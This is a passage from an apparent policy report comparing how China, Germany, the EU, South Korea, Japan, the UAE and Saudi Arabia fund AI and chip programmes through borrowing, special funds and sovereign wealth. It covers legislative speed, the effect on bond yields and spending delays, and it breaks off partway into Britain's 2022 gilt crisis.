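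Construction was not especially fast either. Workers began clearing the land at Horinger in October 2023, the first building was running by June 2025, and the site reached its current capacity in August 2026. That is almost three years, compared with four months for xAI's first Colossus cluster. Waiting for chips may have caused part of the delay.

American policy can change China's computing power faster than Chinese spending can. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The paper also found that even if Huawei's production rose a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's.

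The best evidence that money still matters is that Chinese companies rent foreign data centers with advanced American chips. The rented capacity equals about a million H100 chips in 2026, or 12 times Horinger's capacity, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. A company with enough money can therefore get around the shortage at home. A government would find it much harder to rely on foreign machines in an emergency, especially for military work. In November 2026 the US government also moved to cut off this remote access, as Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*.

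Over several years, money can reduce the chip shortage. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories increase production. The state chip funds support this kind of expansion. But over the same two years, the amount of computing Nvidia gets from each unit of memory is likely to rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times.

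## Germany's 2025 borrowing reform and the EU's AI gigafactories

In March 2025 German politicians took 17 days to change the constitution so that the government could borrow hundreds of billions of euros for defense and infrastructure. Unlike China's leaders, they needed the votes of a rival party and a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament. In February 2025 the European Union (EU) had announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. By early December 2026 the EU had not chosen a site for any of the large data centers that the plan was meant to fund.

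### The old limit on German debt

Germany wrote its "debt brake" into the constitution in 2009. It limited new federal borrowing to 0.35% of GDP a year. In an economy of about €4.3 trillion, that is €15 billion, or just over a third of what the Pentagon requested for its AI Arsenal. The government could borrow somewhat more in a recession.

Parliament could also suspend the limit in a natural disaster or another unusual emergency beyond the state's control, as it did during the pandemic, but it had to justify the suspension again each year. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court struck down the government's attempt to keep €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing for climate projects. The emergency clause would therefore suit an AI program badly. A rival country's lead in AI might not count as an emergency, and a data center that takes three years to build would need three declarations.

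### From the deal to the constitution

Germany held an election on 23 February 2025. On the evening of 4 March Friedrich Merz, the conservative leader who was about to become chancellor, announced a deal with the Social Democrats, his likely coalition partners. It had three main parts:

- Defense spending above 1% of GDP would no longer count toward the debt brake.
- A special fund could borrow €500 billion for infrastructure over 12 years.
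- The 16 federal states, which had not been allowed to run structural deficits, could together borrow 0.35% of GDP a year.

The defense exemption has no upper limit. If Germany spends 3.5% of GDP on defense, or about €150 billion, the first €43 billion counts toward the debt brake and the government can borrow the other €107 billion. The infrastructure fund is worth about 11.5% of GDP, close to the share China committed in its 2008 stimulus. Germany planned to spend the money over 12 years, while China planned to spend its stimulus over about two.

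Merz hurried to pass the package before the newly elected parliament was due to meet on 25 March. Euronews (2025) reported that the far-left Die Linke and the far-right Alternative for Germany would be able to block it in the new parliament. The conservatives, the Social Democrats and the Greens would have 413 of the 630 seats there, seven short of two-thirds. In the outgoing parliament, the same three parties had 520 seats and needed 489 votes.

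Members of four other parties asked the Constitutional Court to stop the old parliament from meeting, according to Oppenhoff's *Bundestag adopts historic fiscal package* (2025). The court refused because a German parliament keeps its full powers until the next one convenes. The vote was legal, but it let an outgoing parliament commit its successor to a decade of debt. Merz had also campaigned against loosening the debt brake quickly.

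The deal could not pass without the Greens, who would not be part of the coming government. The day after the announcement, their co-leader Katharina Dröge said their support "remains open" and called a reform of the debt brake more honest than special funds, according to MNI's *EGBS*. They reached an agreement about ten days later. DW reports that the Greens secured €100 billion of the infrastructure money for the government's climate fund. According to the law firm Noerr (2025), they also obtained constitutional wording that the €500 billion must pay for additional investment, and widened the defense exemption to include civil protection, the intelligence services, the security of computer systems and aid to countries under illegal attack.

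The Bundestag, the lower house, passed the amendment on 18 March by 513 votes to 207 (Oppenhoff counts 512 in favor). The Bundesrat, the upper house, which represents the states, approved it on 21 March with 53 of its 69 votes, seven more than necessary, according to Rahn's *Germany* (2025). Clean Energy Wire lists four states that abstained. The others had good reason to agree, because the deal gave them €100 billion of the fund as well as their new borrowing rights. The federal president had signed the amendment by 24 March, according to *Federal President has signed the amendment to the Basic Law* (2025) on the government-backed site deutschland.de.

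The climate fund and the states together received two-fifths of the €500 billion. As with the CARES Act, a minority that could have blocked the law settled for a share of the money. Germany had taken much longer over a smaller change in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, when creating a €100 billion fund for its armed forces took more than three months from announcement to final vote.

The reform also makes a later surge in German AI spending easier. The government can now borrow without a fixed limit for military AI, AI for its spy agencies, and cyber defense. This borrowing needs only a simple majority in the annual budget vote. Civilian data centers do not qualify, but the infrastructure fund can pay for digital projects and research.

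### What lenders charged

The announcement surprised investors. MNI reports that the yield on ten-year German government bonds rose by 30 basis points on 5 March, to 2.79%, the largest one-day increase since 1990. The yield had been 2.37% a week before 7 March (Börse Frankfurt, 2025), and it reached 2.93% on 6 March. The bank Berenberg (2025) puts the rise at 40 basis points within a week, from 2.5%. Ten-year yields also rose more than two-year yields, which suggests investors were reacting to many years of extra borrowing and not just to an expected change in central bank interest rates.

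Germany could afford the increase, and investors kept lending to it. If the government borrowed the whole €500 billion at 2.9% instead of 2.5%, it would pay an extra €2 billion a year, or about 0.05% of GDP. It would also pay more whenever it replaced old debt. Yields fell back to about 2.5% in April 2025, when new American tariffs sent investors looking for safe assets, but they had returned to about 2.9% by the end of the year.

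Germany could borrow on this scale because its debt started at about 62% of GDP, compared with about 113% for France. Borrowing costs also rose for other euro countries, which received none of the money. FXStreet's *Eurozone bond market spillovers from the jump in Bund yields* (2025) describes this effect as sizeable. If several European governments borrowed heavily for AI at once, each would make the others' borrowing more expensive.

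### How much Germany has spent

The constitutional change allowed the government to borrow, but parliament still had to create the fund and pass a budget. The new government took office in May, and the Bundestag passed both laws on 18 September 2025, six and a half months after the deal. Ministries spent most of that year under temporary rules that restricted new projects.

The fund borrowed about €24 billion of the €37 billion budgeted for 2025. The 2026 budget allowed about €59 billion more. If ministries spent all of that, the fund would have paid out about €83 billion by the end of 2026, a sixth of the total. If they again spent only two-thirds of the budgeted amount, it would have paid out closer to €63 billion, an eighth of the total. The defense budget grew faster, reaching about €108 billion for 2026, including the older fund for the armed forces.

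Economists have also complained that much of the infrastructure money replaced ordinary spending. If the regular budget had €10 billion for railways, for example, the government could pay for the same railways from the fund and use the €10 billion for pensions or tax cuts. The fund's accounts would then show €10 billion of investment, but total spending on railways would not have increased.

The ifo Institute, an economic research center in Munich, calculated that federal investment in 2025 was only €1.3 billion higher than in 2024, and concluded that about 95% of the fund's borrowing that year had not paid for additional investment. The first year is a harsh test because the budget passed late and construction takes time to begin. But in November 2025, the government's council of economic advisers reviewed the plans for later years and expected less than half of the fund's spending to be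 additional.

The Greens' wording did not prevent this substitution because the rule implementing that wording is weak. The government meets the requirement if investment makes up at least 10% of the regular budget, after some adjustments, even if it cuts existing programs. A government could do the same with an AI fund, much as the White House relabelled existing science money for the Genesis Mission.

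### What was in the €200 billion

On 11 February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive body), announced the InvestAI initiative at an AI summit in Paris. Agence Europe's *European Commission announces €200 billion AI investment initiative* reports that she wanted Europe to be "one of the leading AI continents". The initiative aimed to "mobilise" €200 billion, about 1.1% of the EU's GDP. In EU documents, "mobilise" means that the total includes public money plus whatever the Commission expects others to add.

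Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of the €200 billion total, partly for things they would have done anyway. The EU planned to add the other €50 billion, including a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, which are data centers with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Even the €50 billion included little new public money. According to *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (European Commission, 2025), the Commission's first contribution would come from existing programs for research, digital technology and investment. National governments could add money that the EU had already set aside for their poorer regions.

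In July 2026, the Commission opened the competition to build the gigafactories and described the plan as worth €30 billion, or about $34 billion. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, up to four medium-sized projects can each get up to €100 million from the EU in a first phase and up to €400 million in a second. Up to three larger projects can each get up to €200 million and then up to €800 million. Member states are to match these amounts.

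| Source of money | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, first phase | €1 billion | Firm, from the current EU budget |
| Member states, first phase | €1 billion | Some commitments still awaiting national budgets |
| EU, second phase | €4 billion | Depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028 |
| Member states, second phase | €4 billion | Meant to match the EU money |
| Private investors | At least €20 billion | Hoped for |

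In *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), the digital rights group Open Future makes the same point about the first row, that the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion. This is redirected money and amounts to half a percent of the original headline figure.

Sedlák, in *Sliby vs. realita*, a report for the Czech site Lupa.cz, says the Commission first wanted to invest €20 billion and ended up with €10 billion. The cut may be smaller than it looks, because the 2025 fund was also supposed to include other investors' money. Meanwhile, the number of planned sites rose from four in February 2025 to five and then seven, after strong interest from member states, according to Euronext. Each government wants a site on its own territory, so the EU spreads a modest sum over at least seven countries, although a single large cluster would be better for training the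 biggest models.

The EU and 18 member states will buy computing time from the winners of the gigafactory call rather than give them construction grants. EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and national governments buy supercomputers, describes these governments and the EU as an "anchor customer" in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). This guaranteed demand is meant to make it easier for the winners to borrow. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by Open Future, cites a Commission estimate that each site needs at least €4 billion to €5 billion. In the first phase, a large site would get at most €400 million from the EU and member states together, a tenth of the cost or less. Private lenders would have to supply nearly everything else before they knew whether the second phase had money.

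The seven sites would have at least 600,000 chips if all reached full size. If each chip were as powerful as two or three H100s, the sites together would have about 1 to 1.5 times the computing power Colossus 2 had in 2026. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, notes that the chips would still come from America. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winning bidders get them.

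### Twenty-two months without a winner

The Commission began quickly, and by June 2025 it had received 77 informal proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, according to its project page. But EuroHPC's founding law did not cover gigafactories, so member states had to amend it first. The amendment took effect on 20 January 2026, eleven months after the Paris speech (European Commission, *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities*, 2026).

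EuroHPC JU had told applicants to expect the official call in February 2026 or later. It came on 30 July, with a deadline of 12 November. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived. This is weak evidence that companies had lost interest, because three weeks remained and bidders for large contracts tend to submit close to the deadline.

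On 5 November EuroHPC postponed the deadline for the medium-sized projects again, to 4 February 2027. It explained in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) that member states needed time to finish their budget procedures and commit their share. At the end of November the deadline for the larger projects moved to 30 December to give bidders more time. Spain is competing for one of the larger projects with a group that includes the Catalan government, Banco Santander and Telefónica, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

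The delays annoyed companies that were ready to build. Jan Kavalírek works on the Czech bid for České Radiokomunikace, which is already building a data center near Prague. He told Sedlák that another unexpected postponement did not look very professional and that Europe needed to invest instead of waiting for more paperwork.

The Commission still expected to choose winners in early 2027, although the later deadline leaves little time to judge the medium-sized bids. The sites have up to 18 months from signature to begin operating, so the first machines might start in the second half of 2028, about three and a half years after the announcement.

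### Why the EU budget cannot surge

National governments set the limits of the EU budget for seven years at a time, currently 2021 to 2027. Changing them requires the agreement of all 27 governments and the consent of the European Parliament. The EU treaties also require the budget to balance, so the EU can't run a deficit to fund an ordinary program, as the US and German governments can.

The EU's budget is also small, at roughly €200 billion a year, or a little over 1% of the EU's GDP. About two-thirds of it goes to farmers and poorer regions. An AI program costing 0.8% of the EU's GDP, the share of US GDP that Apollo took at its peak, would use most of the budget. The reserves for unexpected events are a few billion euros a year.

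In June 2023, partway through the seven-year budget, the Commission asked for an additional €10 billion for strategic technologies, including AI, along with aid for Ukraine and other items. Hungary blocked the whole package in December over Ukraine. When all 27 governments agreed in February 2024, they gave the technology program €1.5 billion, all of it for defense research.

The gigafactories face the same timing constraint. Four-fifths of the planned EU money has to come from a budget that starts in January 2028, so even if an AI breakthrough came in 2026 or 2027, that share would not be available sooner unless governments agreed on another source.

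### Borrowing together

The EU has twice found a way to raise large sums outside its normal budget. In May 2020 the Commission proposed to borrow €750 billion, over 5% of the EU's GDP, to help countries recover from the pandemic. It would sell bonds in the EU's name and pass the money to governments as grants and loans. The EU recorded the money as income set aside for a special purpose, so the ordinary budget still balanced on paper. To reassure lenders, member states promised to pay up to an extra 0.6% of their national income each year if it was needed to repay the debt.

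National leaders negotiated for more than four days before agreeing to the plan on 21 July 2020, eight weeks after the proposal. But all 27 countries had to ratify the commitment backing the bonds, and Germany's Constitutional Court held up its ratification for several weeks. The Commission sold the first bonds in June 2021 and made the first payments from the main fund in August, more than 14 months after the proposal.

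The second scheme, SAFE, lends governments up to €150 billion (about 0.8% of the EU's GDP) for weapons and other military equipment. Von der Leyen announced it on 4 March 2025, the same day as Merz's deal, and governments adopted it 84 days later, on 27 May. They used an EU treaty article for economic emergencies, which requires only a large majority of governments and doesn't require a vote in the European Parliament. The Parliament later sued over the use of this article. No country had to ratify anything, because unused room in existing budget guarantees backed the loans.

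SAFE moved faster partly because it only makes loans. Each country must repay what it borrows, so nobody had to decide which countries would pay for the others. Governments still had to submit spending plans, and they approved the first ones in early 2026, nearly a year after the announcement.

Governments can use SAFE loans to buy military AI. They could create a similar loan scheme for civilian AI under the treaty article behind SAFE, probably within about three months if most of them agreed that there was an emergency. Countries that pay higher interest than the EU would benefit most, though the loans would add to debts that are often already large. Germany did not apply for a SAFE loan because it can borrow just as cheaply on its own. A grant program on the scale of the EU's 2020 program would help indebted countries more, but it would probably need new guarantees and another ratification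 by all 27 member states.

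## South Korea, Japan and the Gulf states

In spring 2025, South Korea's parliament approved funding for 10,000 AI chips 13 days after the cabinet did. The first outside users were due to get access about eight months after the vote. The EU had announced its gigafactory plan before the Korean cabinet acted, but still had no site in early December 2026. Japan has the highest debt ratio of any rich country, yet it adds chip funding almost every year through extra budgets. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, rulers can commit billions of dollars of state wealth to AI without a vote.

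### South Korea's 2025 extra budget

On 18 April 2025 the South Korean cabinet approved a supplementary budget of 12.2 trillion won for wildfire recovery, trade and AI. It planned to borrow two-thirds of the money, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Debt-Financed Supplementary Budget Raises Fiscal Deficit-to-GDP Ratio from 2.8% to 3.2%*. The country had only an acting president at the time. The Constitutional Court had removed Yoon Suk Yeol from office two weeks earlier, and an election was due in June.

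The National Assembly, where the opposition held a majority, raised the supplementary budget to 13.8 trillion won (0.5% of GDP) and passed it on 1 May. The Asia Business Daily's *Speeding Up Execution of 13.8 Trillion Won Supplementary Budget* calls this the fastest passage of such a budget in 20 years. AI received 1.9 trillion won (0.07% of GDP), slightly more than the government had asked for, according to the same newspaper's *AI Supplementary Budget of 1.9 Trillion Won Finalized*. The same share of US GDP would be about $24 billion, or half the Pentagon's AI Arsenal request.

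The Assembly has one chamber and passes budgets by simple majority. The constitution bars its members from increasing any item without the government's consent, which leaves less to bargain over. The AI money was also bundled with aid for people whose homes had burned down, which neither main party wanted to delay. By contrast, the American intelligence agencies' request for chips may have been attached to money for an unpopular war.

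On 28 July South Korea's government chose Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao to buy about 13,000 Nvidia chips for 1.46 trillion won, as The Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, and NHN to Secure GPUs with 1.5 Trillion Won Budget* reports. The companies install the chips in their own buildings rather than in a new government data center. They keep about a fifth of the chips for their own use, and the government allocates the rest to researchers and firms.

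South Korea's government promised to secure 10,000 chips by the end of 2025. The first had arrived by 1 December, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Initial Batch of Nvidia GPUs Arrives in Korea*. Kakao planned to open its share to selected projects in a test service on 2 January 2026. NHN Cloud, which has more than half of the chips, has supplied users since 1 April, according to DigitalToday. The government therefore missed its target by a few months at most.

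The vote took less than two weeks, choosing the companies took three months, and delivery took another four. This is still one of the quickest public purchases of AI computing on record, which the government achieved by paying firms that already had buildings, power and engineers. But the purchase was small: the chips' combined raw speed matches that of roughly 26,000 Nvidia H100s, about a third of the speed of Huawei's site at Horinger.

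### The National Growth Fund

In September 2025 the new president, Lee Jae Myung, went much further with a 150 trillion won fund for AI, chips, batteries and other advanced industries. It equals 5.7% of GDP, or a little over 1% a year for five years. Half is to come from state-guaranteed bonds and half from banks, pension funds and other private investors. The Financial Services Commission's *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025) divides the total into 50 trillion won for infrastructure, 50 trillion for cheap loans and 50 trillion for shares in companies, mostly bought through other funds.

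The Korea Development Bank, a policy bank, manages the guaranteed bonds and contributes enough money to cover the interest. The budget supplied only 1 trillion won for 2026. According to the Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025), that money takes the first losses. If an investment fund holding 100 billion won, including 10 billion from the budget, loses 15 billion, the budget loses its full 10 billion and the other investors share the remaining 5 billion. A small appropriation can therefore attract much more money, as with American federal loans, but taxpayers also back the 75 trillion won of bonds.

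The fund opened on 11 December 2025, three months after the government presented it. Companies, ministries and local governments had already proposed more than 100 projects worth about 153 trillion won. By March the fund had approved 6.6 trillion won for four large projects (Financial News, 2026). One was a chip plant for Samsung, which received a 2.5 trillion won loan at a very low interest rate, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Pyeongtaek Plant 5 Selected*. Samsung could easily have borrowed elsewhere, so the loan may have done little to speed up the plant.

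Smaller AI companies had more to gain from the fund. At the end of April it approved 560 billion won for Upstage, a start-up that trains language models, and 400 billion won for shares in a new AI computing center, according to The Korea Times (2026). The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026) reports that the fund had provided more than 8 trillion won (0.3% of GDP) to AI-related firms through November, and that the regulator plans over 10 trillion won more in 2027.

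The fund's total approvals for all industries had passed 32 trillion won by early December, above the year's target of 30 trillion, according to 박 (2026), *국민성장펀드에 7.2조원 뭉칫돈···첨단산업 모험자본 공급 본격화*. Companies will draw much of this money over several years, and some of it doesn't come from public funds. In November the fund approved a 2.2 trillion won package for the carmaker Hyundai to buy about 20,000 AI chips. Of this, 1.2 trillion won comes from the state-backed half of the fund, according to 도 (2026), *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인*. The headline figure for support also includes 763 billion won from private lenders and 225 billion from Hyundai's own companies.

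Private investors have responded unevenly. Investment firms raised 7.2 trillion won for the fund's pooled investments, 89% more than planned. The first sale of shares to the public sold out in five working days. But the second, in October, raised only 520 billion won of a planned 600 billion after the stock market weakened, according to 안 (2026), in *2차 국민참여성장펀드 완판 실패...목표액 86.6% 판매 그쳐*. The Financial Services Commission both promotes the fund and regulates the banks it asks to contribute, so banks may find it hard to refuse.

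The fund's speed also brought criticism. At a parliamentary hearing in October, 박 reports, an opposition member said that the investment committee had approved all 30 proposals put to it and that some of its members had direct interests in the companies. Lee Eog-weon, the regulator's chairman, replied that the fund had safeguards against conflicts of interest. Approving every proposal gives outsiders little reason to think the committee would stop a bad one, although staff may have removed weak proposals before the committee saw them.

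South Korea has room to spend more. Its government debt was only about 48% of GDP in 2025, and the AI boom has since raised tax revenue from its chipmakers. In July the government decided to enlarge the National Growth Fund to 200 trillion won (박 and 김, 2026, *국민성장펀드 50조 늘려 200조… 우주항공 등 미래전략산업도 지원*). It also expects to start a separate Future Fund in 2027 with at least 200 trillion won of the extra tax revenue (The Korea Herald, 2026, *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr*). The proposed 2027 budget raises spending by 12.8%, and revenue is still forecast to exceed spending (Jun, 2026, *Gov't bets big on AI, chips to break low-growth cycle*).

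This money depends on the industry it is meant to support. If demand for AI chips fell, South Korea would lose tax revenue just as its AI companies needed more help. It would still owe the $350 billion of investment promised to the United States, which the Assembly approved by 226 votes to 8 (JURIST, *South Korea commits $350 billion to US strategic industries*, 2026).

### Japan's 10 trillion yen plan

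In November 2024 Japan's prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, announced more than 10 trillion yen ($65 billion) of public support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. That is about 1.6% of GDP, or 0.2 to 0.3% a year. Around 6 trillion yen was for subsidies and research contracts, and the rest was for share purchases and loan guarantees. The government hopes the plan will lead to 50 trillion yen of public and private investment over ten years, according to the OECD.

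Japan could begin quickly because its parliament, the Diet, passes a supplementary budget almost every year. The government usually announces a spending package in autumn, the cabinet approves the budget a week or two later, and the Diet votes before the new year. In 2024 the cabinet approved the budget on 29 November and the Diet passed it 18 days later, on 17 December, which was 36 days after Prime Minister Ishiba announced his AI funding plan. In 2025 the Diet again passed the budget 18 days after cabinet approval, though it was much larger, at 18.3 trillion yen. By the time of Ishiba's plan, supplementary budgets had given the chip industry about 4 trillion yen, according to Verdict's *Japan pledges 65bn AI funding*.

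Japanese ministries can ask for urgent money every autumn without first persuading politicians that there is a crisis, but companies can't be sure how much will come the next year. The government has begun moving chip money into its ordinary budget, where the industry ministry's yearly allocation for AI and chips rose from about 330 billion yen in fiscal 2025 to 1.23 trillion in fiscal 2026. The OECD describes this as a near quadrupling, but total spending probably rose much less, since extra budgets had supplied most of the money before.

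Ishiba said the plan would not use deficit bonds, and his industry minister ruled out higher taxes. In 2025 the Diet instead authorized a new kind of government debt, which DIGITIMES calls "Advanced Semiconductor/AI Technology Bonds". The government plans to repay these bonds from specified income, such as dividends on shares it owns, whereas ordinary deficit bonds have no income assigned to them. This distinction helps politicians defend the plan, but the new bonds add to the debt ratio like any others, and the dividends used for chips can't fund anything else.

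### Rapidus and TSMC

The largest recipient is Rapidus, which eight Japanese firms, including Toyota and Sony, founded in 2022 to make the most advanced chips. Japan had fallen many years behind TSMC in this technology. Rapidus aims to start mass production in fiscal 2027.

Japan's industry ministry approved up to 802.5 billion yen for Rapidus in March 2025, less than five months after Ishiba's announcement, and added 631.5 billion yen in April 2026. Nation Thailand's *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production* (2026) puts total support at 2.454 trillion yen, while DigitalToday's *Japan to inject about 6 trillion won into Rapidus* gives 2.35 trillion and counts share purchases separately. The government's first purchase of Rapidus shares, worth about 100 billion yen, probably explains the difference.

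Japan's government bought another 150 billion yen of shares in Rapidus in June, according to Argus' *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026). TrendForce (2025) reports that the government planned to bring its total support to 2.9 trillion yen by fiscal 2027, partly by exchanging state-funded buildings and machines for shares. That total is about 0.4% of Japan's GDP, for one company that had not yet sold chips in large numbers. As a share of GDP, it is about twice the whole CHIPS Act appropriation in the United States.

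Japan decides on support for Rapidus one year at a time, so it can stop if the company misses its technical goals. After the government has spent 2.9 trillion yen, however, a minister would find it hard to refuse the next installment. Industry minister Ryosei Akazawa has already called Rapidus a project that "must succeed for the national interest".

Subsidies for an established chipmaker have worked faster. TSMC announced plans for its first Japanese factory in October 2021. The Diet appropriated money in an extra budget that December, and the ministry approved a subsidy of up to 476 billion yen in June 2022. TSMC opened the factory in February 2024 and began mass production by the end of that year. Japan took six months to get from the appropriation to an approved subsidy, while the United States took 25 months to get from the CHIPS Act to its first final factory award. Japan had one company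 to negotiate with and had designed the subsidy around its factory. The factory was also easier to build than TSMC's in Arizona because it makes older kinds of chips, but that doesn't explain the quicker paperwork.

### What happened to Japanese bond yields

Japan's government debt is about 230% of GDP. The government could carry it cheaply for decades because interest rates were close to zero and the central bank bought about half of all government bonds, but both conditions have weakened.

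The yield on ten-year Japanese government bonds rose from about 1.1% at the start of 2025 to about 2.1% at the end. The 30-year yield started the year at about 2.3% and passed 3% in May, after few investors bid at an auction of 20-year bonds. On 20 January 2026 it rose by more than 25 basis points, to about 3.9%, and the 40-year yield passed 4% for the first time. Yields fell back over the following weeks.

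Analysts' main explanations in May 2025 were that the Bank of Japan was raising interest rates to fight inflation and buying fewer bonds, and that life insurers, traditionally the main buyers of very long bonds, had also cut their purchases. In November analysts paid more attention to the spending plans of the new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, whose 21.3 trillion yen package was the largest since the pandemic. The January jump came a day after Takaichi called an early election and promised to suspend the sales tax on food for two years, which would cost about 5 trillion yen a year.

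The chip and AI plan was at most a minor cause of the rise in yields. It costs about 1.4 trillion yen a year, less than a third of the food tax promise, and investors had known about it since 2024. But higher yields make every later program more expensive. The central government owes about 1,100 trillion yen in bonds. If the average interest rate on that debt rises by one percentage point, the government will eventually pay an extra 11 trillion yen a year, more than the cost of the whole seven-year chip plan. Interest payments rise slowly because only part of the debt falls due each year, and inflation also increases tax revenue.

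A government in this position can still afford an AI program of 1% of GDP. But investors may take a sudden announcement as a sign that it no longer controls its budget, and demand higher interest rates on all its borrowing. The tax promise shows that a small sum can be enough to cause this, since 5 trillion yen is less than 1% of Japan's GDP.

### How Gulf rulers commit money to AI

The UAE and Saudi Arabia can avoid both the legislature and the bond market because much of their oil income is held in sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Once a fund's board approves an investment, its managers pay for it by using cash, selling other assets or borrowing, and the spending never enters the national budget.

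The ruling family controls these boards in Abu Dhabi, the richest of the UAE's seven emirates. The emirate set up MGX in March 2024 to invest in AI, with Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund, and G42, an AI company, as founding partners. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42. The UAE's 40-member federal assembly only advises the government, so it could not block an MGX investment.

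The Emirati investment firm MGX was founded in March 2024 and bought shares in OpenAI that October. In January 2025 it joined Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to build data centers in the United States, reportedly committing about $7 billion. That is 1.3% of the UAE's GDP. The same share of American GDP would be more than $400 billion.

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) had about $913 billion at the end of 2024. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the fund, the council that oversees it, and Humain, the AI company that PIF launched on 12 May 2025. The king appoints all 150 members of the advisory assembly. Humain announced large chip purchases from Nvidia and a joint plan with AMD worth up to $10 billion the day after its launch, during a visit by President Trump. It led a $900 million investment in the American video AI company Luma in November 2025 and later put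 $3 billion into xAI.

The table compares these plans with the Korean and Japanese ones. For the Asian programs, it dates the first spending from the first known choice of supplier or approval of a large payment, because governments seldom publish payment dates.

| Commitment | Size | Share of GDP | Announced | First spending | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI money in the extra budget | 1.9 trillion won | 0.07% | April 2025 | Chip buyers chosen, July 2025 | 3 |
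| South Korea, National Growth Fund | 150 trillion won | 5.7% | September 2025 | Samsung loan, February 2026 | 5 |
| Japan, chip and AI plan | 10 trillion yen | 1.6% | November 2024 | Rapidus support, March 2025 | 5 |
| UAE, MGX | $100 billion (reported goal) | 18% | March 2024 | OpenAI shares, October 2024 | 7 |
| Saudi Arabia, Humain's investment fund | $10 billion (planned) | 0.8% | May 2025 | Luma investment, November 2025 | 6 |

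The Gulf states were no faster by this measure, even though they needed no vote. MGX and Humain were new organizations that had to hire staff and find companies willing to sell them shares. A ruler could probably add money to an existing investment within days.

### What limits the Gulf states

Abu Dhabi has far more money to spare than Saudi Arabia. Its funds hold about $1.7 trillion, roughly three times the UAE's GDP, and the UAE has only about a million citizens to support. Selling 2% of the funds' assets would raise $34 billion, or 6% of GDP. The funds could raise that within weeks by selling listed shares and bonds, though stakes in private companies, ports and property take much longer to sell.

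Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) can't easily move its wealth into AI. About four-fifths of its assets are in Saudi Arabia, including shares in the oil company Aramco and huge construction projects such as the planned city of Neom. Few buyers would want an unfinished city, and in 2024 PIF reduced the stated value of its largest projects by 12%. PIF also depends on new money from the state. The government needs an oil price of about $90 a barrel to balance its budget, according to IMF estimates, and prices were well below that in 2025. Aramco cut its dividends by nearly a third that year, and the government's deficit rose to about 5% of GDP. A large AI program would therefore compete for money with projects that the crown prince has already started.

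The United States can also block sales of Nvidia's best chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which, unlike South Korea, need an American export license to buy them. The United States requires the license because its officials fear that China could get hold of the chips or use them remotely. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States agreed on a plan that would reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. In return, the UAE promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as powerful as those it builds at home, which roughly doubles what it must spend for each data center it builds at home.

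The licenses came slowly. In November 2025, six months after the agreement, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. For G42, that was 7% of the reported yearly ceiling. Microsoft had separate licenses to bring chips into the UAE for its own data centers. Gulf rulers can't speed up licensing by spending more, although investing in American companies may help persuade the US government.

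Construction has lagged further behind the announcements. G42 and its American partners plan a campus in Abu Dhabi that would use 5 gigawatts of power, but the first stage, due in 2026, is 200 megawatts, or 4% of the total. Humain has said it will have 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and started with two sites of about 100 megawatts each. The UAE and Saudi Arabia can both build power plants quickly and have plenty of land, gas and sunshine. But planners had mostly ignored the danger of attack, and in March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE. Insurers and foreign partners will now want to know how the new data centers will be defended.

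## Britain's 2022 bond crisis and the cost of borrowing for AI

On 23 September 2022 Britain's finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced £45 billion of tax cuts that he planned to fund by borrowing (Dunton, 2022, *Bank of England chief calls mini-budget fallout ‘unprecedented’*). The government withdrew most of the cuts within 24 days because investors were selling its bonds faster than markets could absorb them. The tax cuts were worth about 1.8% of Britain's GDP. An AI program that took the same share of GDP as Apollo did at its peak would cost less than half as much.

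### From the tax cuts to the reversal

British government bonds, called gilts, pay fixed interest, so their prices fall when investors demand a higher yield. If a 30-year gilt sells for £100 and pays £3 a year, its price will fall to about £83 when new £100 gilts start to pay £4.

Investors had several reasons to demand higher interest rates. Inflation was close to 10%. Kwarteng had dismissed the Treasury's top official and presented the plan without the usual forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent budget watchdog, so investors had no independent official estimate of its effect on the debt. The government was also paying for energy subsidies, and it raised its planned borrowing for the year from £131.5 billion to £193.9 billion. Two days after presenting the plan, Kwarteng said more tax cuts were to come.

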